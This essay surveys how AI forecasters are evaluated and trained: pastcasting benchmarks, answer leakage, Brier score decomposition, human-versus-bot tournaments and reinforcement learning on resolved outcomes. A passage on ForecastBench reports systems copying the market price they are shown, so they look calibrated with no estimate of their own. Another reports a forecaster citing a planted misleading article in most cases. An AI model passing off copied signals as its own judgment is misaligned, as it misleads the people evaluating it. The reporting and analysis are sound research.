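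Observing an outcome gives a model different evidence from reading about it. Suppose a model believes that a program sorts a list correctly. If it reads the documentation, it learns what somebody thought the program did when they wrote it, which may include the same mistake as the model's training text. If it runs the program on a list, the output depends on what the program actually does, regardless of any mistake in either text.

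An observation can still mislead a model. Sorting one list correctly doesn't prove that a program will sort every list correctly, and the model may test the wrong thing or misread the result. The result also reaches the model as text, so the model needs some way to tell a program's output from someone's claim about that output. In the misleading-passage experiment, the models had only the text to judge by.

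For many questions, such as who held an office in 1950, a model can't observe the answer and must rely on what people wrote. Its best check is to look for sources that don't draw on each other, such as an official record and a newspaper of the time. Predicting a later event is a cleaner test, because nothing written before the event can contain its outcome.

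## Forecasting events that have not yet happened

When a model forecasts an event, nobody knows the outcome yet, and no mistake in the model's training text or search results can affect it. After a few hundred forecasts, the outcomes show how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right.

Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, runs FutureEval, a live benchmark that tests AI forecasters on future events. A live test can take weeks or months to produce a score. Researchers who need results sooner use *pastcasting*, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened but came after its training data ended. They can score the forecasts immediately, but they have to keep the model from seeing the answers.

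### Choosing questions without giving away the answers

The Forecasting Research Institute runs another live benchmark, ForecastBench. According to Epoch AI, it takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from data such as share prices. In these markets, people bet on an outcome, and the price of a bet serves as the crowd's estimate of the outcome's probability.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, needed far more questions than prediction markets offer, so they had a language model write them from news articles. One question was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. A second model checked the questions and rewrote any that gave away the answer. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer, although the first model had been told not to include it. When the team trained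 a model without removing these leaks, it got worse at forecasting.

Writing questions from articles that report the outcome also affects which events get included. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) criticises an earlier benchmark for choosing events after the fact in this way. The question about Ukraine exists only because a newspaper reported an appointment. Expected events that never happened are less likely to produce an article, and therefore a question.

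Search results can also leak answers, even when the search engine is limited to pages from before a certain date, because publishers update old articles and later events can influence the ranking. Chandak and colleagues therefore searched fixed monthly snapshots of the news and used only articles published at least a month before the question's resolution date. Another benchmark searches the live web and filters the results with a program that is given the answer. But the filtering itself leaks information if the program removes more pages when the answer is yes.

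A model may also remember the outcome from its training. *WorldReasoner* (2026) reports that models without search were less accurate on questions that opened after their training data ended, which suggests they remembered some of the earlier answers. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses, cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier score when researchers asked models to pretend not to know. A pastcasting set therefore becomes unusable for newer models, and its makers have to keep replacing it.

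### What one outcome can show

If a model gives an event an 80% chance and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.8², or 0.64. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. But if the true chance was 80%, the first forecast was the better one. It scores 0.04 when the event happens, so its average is

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

The 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. One outcome can make a good forecast look bad, so a test needs many events.

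The average Brier score over many events splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + b(1 − b)

Here b is the share of events that happened. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened. Refinement, which corresponds to discrimination, measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. The last term is the score for a forecast that gives every event the probability b. Such a forecast is perfectly calibrated but has no refinement.

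### Whether agents consider how they might be wrong

In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) used this split to compare search agents. The researchers work at FutureSearch, which builds and sells forecasting agents. Their pastcasting test has 1,417 questions from October 2025, mostly about politics, policy and the economy, with about 10,100 saved web pages for each question. An agent could search and read these pages in up to ten rounds before giving a probability.

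They also built an agent that combines several runs, uses forecasts on related questions and adjusts its probabilities according to past calibration. The table compares it with three commercial models on the 1,367 questions that all of them completed.

| Agent | Brier score | Calibration error | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's agent | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.081 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.075 |
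| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.152 | 0.010 | 0.056 |

Based on these figures, giving every event the same probability b would have scored about 0.20, so all four agents had useful information about individual events. Most of the gap between Opus and GPT-5.4 comes from refinement. A fifth agent, using Grok 4.20, completed 1,300 questions and had a calibration error of only 0.003, but its refinement was 0.039 and its Brier score was the worst, at 0.165.

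Liptay and colleagues then looked at how the agents explained their forecasts. For each explanation, they had Gemini rank the prominence of ten habits that the psychologist Philip Tetlock associates with good human forecasters. Three of the habits concern what a forecaster may have missed: doing a *pre-mortem* (imagining that the forecast has failed and asking why), considering how someone else would read the evidence, and allowing for wildcards, meaning events outside any trend. The table gives the percentage of explanations in which each habit ranked among the top three.

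| Agent | Pre-mortem | Other perspectives | Wildcards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's agent | 37.8 | 20.3 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.5 | 5.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

In *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness*, a post for the company, Schwarz (2026) adds up each row and says that FutureSearch's agent focuses on these habits 61% of the time, compared with 15% for Opus, 9% for GPT-5.4 and 7% for Gemini. The sum counts an explanation twice if two of the habits are in its top three, so the true share for FutureSearch's agent could be from 38% to 61%.

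The most accurate agent spends far more of its explanations on how it might be wrong. Schwarz says the company doesn't know whether this is why it is more accurate, and there are good reasons to doubt it. FutureSearch designed its agent's explanations to include sections on the strongest arguments for and against, so they would mention possible failures even if doing so didn't improve the forecast. Averaging four agents' forecasts, with no extra reflection, achieved nearly half of the improvement over Opus, with a Brier score of 0.125. Among the three commercial models, Gemini used these habits least but was more accurate than GPT-5.4.

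The ranking also limits each explanation to its top three habits. Searching for information was one of the three in 84% to 97% of the commercial models' explanations but only 38% of those from FutureSearch's agent, which left more room for other habits in the agent's explanations. A better test would randomly assign agents to write a pre-mortem or not. But Liptay and colleagues warn that telling an agent to consider something doesn't ensure that it does, so a written pre-mortem might not affect the probability.

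For example, in one of their case studies, Opus gave a 72% chance that a Nigerian university union would call a new strike of at least a week before the end of 2025. It relied heavily on a union leader's statement that there would be "no going back". Opus had also read that the union would meet again before deciding, but left this condition out of its final reasoning. The two sides reached an agreement, and there was no such strike.

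### AI and skilled human forecasters

The fairest way to compare models with people is to have both answer the same questions at the same time. Metaculus does this each season with a team of its best human forecasters, called Pros, and a team of the ten best AI forecasters, called bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bots' score against the Pros |
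|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the latest difference between the Pro and bot teams is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The large gap of 2025 has gone, though this doesn't prove the teams are equally good. Individually, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot.

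This score combines calibration with discrimination. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an analysis of bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025 that helps to separate them. Metaculus applied *Platt scaling*, which fits a smooth curve that converts stated probabilities into corrected ones. The curve makes forecasts more or less extreme without changing their order, so any gain comes from better calibration. The correction improved the Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016, more than the gap between Opus and FutureSearch's agent, although the two tests used different questions. Those bots could therefore have scored better without more information about the events.

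On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer estimated he had spent less than 150 hours on it. The article cautions that entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters and that the cup covers only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, likens such tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests.

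ForecastBench compares AI with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from a company that supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams usually do better.

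Good Judgment also raises a problem that matters more for the hypothesis, which is that ForecastBench shows some systems the current market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked all 527 forecasters on the benchmark as of 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price they had received, and none clearly beat it after correction for the number of tests. A system that copies a well-calibrated price will be well calibrated too, even if it has no estimate of its own uncertainty.

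### Training on outcomes

Resolved questions can also supply a training signal without anyone having to write examples of good reasoning. The model makes a forecast, a program compares it with what happened, and reinforcement learning trains the model to make forecasts that score well.

Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B in this way on about 52,000 questions from the news and 2,000 from Metaculus. For the news questions, the model gave a short answer and a probability that it was right. The reward was a Brier-based score plus one point for a right answer, which is the reward Xuan and colleagues used for search agents with both weights set to 1. Rewarding accuracy alone made the stated probabilities so poor that putting 0% on every answer would have scored better. With the Brier part alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. With both parts,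 this fell to about 4%, and accuracy and calibration improved.

The team then tested the model on 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, which came after the news it had trained on. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) had already reported that a combination of models with this kind of training was more accurate and better calibrated than leading reasoning models on 1,265 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market.

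Small details of training can undermine calibration. GRPO, a common training method, has the model attempt each question several times and reinforces attempts that score above the group's average. The standard version divides each score's difference from that average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *AlphaBet* (2026) explains that this division can distort the probabilities a model learns to report.

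For example, suppose a kind of event happens 70% of the time and the model's forecasts for it are all close to 70%. Under the Brier score, an event that happens pushes the forecast up with a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and one that doesn't pushes it down with a strength of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. The pushes balance on average, since 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.3 × 1.4, so the forecast stays at 70%. The division makes all the pushes equally strong, and because the upward ones are more common, the forecast drifts towards 100%. Chandak and colleagues left the division out.

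Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied another forecaster based on Qwen3 8B and trained on the same collection of news questions. It was still overconfident: answers it gave a 93% probability were right 70% of the time, and answers it gave 75% were right 44% of the time. A probe on layer 21 of 36 had about half the calibration error (0.044 compared with 0.093) but almost the same AUROC (0.756 compared with 0.758). The activations therefore seemed to contain no better ranking of the answers than the model's stated probabilities gave.

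In two general models that the team did not train for forecasting, probes ranked answers better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.78 compared with 0.67 and 0.69. Training on outcomes may therefore help a model state information that would otherwise remain in its activations. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models differ in other ways, and for one of the two general models the difference was no longer statistically significant once the team removed cases where the reasoning already revealed the answer.

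The training did not teach the forecaster to check its sources. When Sarfati and colleagues added one invented, misleading article to the prompt, the forecaster relied on it and openly cited it for 81% of 489 questions. The forecaster had trained on ordinary news, which may have given it no reason to learn to distrust articles.

Chandak and colleagues found that calibration also improved on SimpleQA, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, where the model answered factual and academic questions without search. This is encouraging because the training covered only news events, but an overconfident model can improve its calibration just by lowering its confidence in every answer. Discrimination may transfer less well. For the forecaster that Sarfati and colleagues studied, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.758 to 0.587 on questions from a different news source.

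### Choosing what to observe

All of these tests score the model's forecasts against actual outcomes, but someone else chooses the questions. To test its own beliefs, as the hypothesis proposes it can, a model must identify what it is unsure about and choose an observation that would help resolve it. A forecasting agent does part of this when it decides what to search for.

Liptay and colleagues measured how much choosing their own evidence helped the models by also giving them research summaries prepared by another system. Opus did considerably better with its own research (0.131) than with the summaries (0.153). For the other models, the difference was at most 0.005, and Gemini and Grok did slightly better with the summaries.

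*Do Your Own Research* (2026) comes closest to training a model to choose its observations. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B forecast the outcomes of more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. It chose its own web searches, pages and financial data, all filtered to exclude anything published after the question's cutoff. Its Brier-based reward depended on the final forecast, so training could also reinforce the searches that led to good forecasts. Calibration improved by 30% to 40%, and the average number of searches per attempt fell from 3.8 to 2.25.

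The fall in searches suggests that the model learned which searches to skip, but it doesn't show that the model chose the most informative ones. *AlphaBet* offers a way to examine this by splitting a forecaster's shortfall into the part due to evidence it failed to gather and the part due to the probability it reported given the evidence it had. The claim in *Do Your Own Research* that the trained model beat Claude Opus 4.5 is weak, because the scores were 0.254 and 0.256 on only 265 questions.

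These agents choose what to read, but they can't intervene in the events they forecast. To choose an experiment, they would also have to predict the results of different actions. Forecasters test a related skill with *conditional* questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year before that article that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

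An agent that only has to choose what to read can still miss the most important information. Liptay and colleagues asked whether Brazil's lower house would pass a long-delayed recycling and waste bill by the end of 2025. Opus made 17 searches about bill numbers and procedure and gave a probability of 30%. None of the searches mentioned COP30, the UN climate summit Brazil was about to host, although the summit gave the government a strong reason to pass the bill. The house approved the bill 12 days before the summit opened. In a second run, Opus found the connection but still gave only 35%.

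FutureSearch's agent had forecast 70%, for a Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.49 for Opus's first forecast. During training, a reward based on these scores would indicate that a forecast was poor, but not which search the model should have made.
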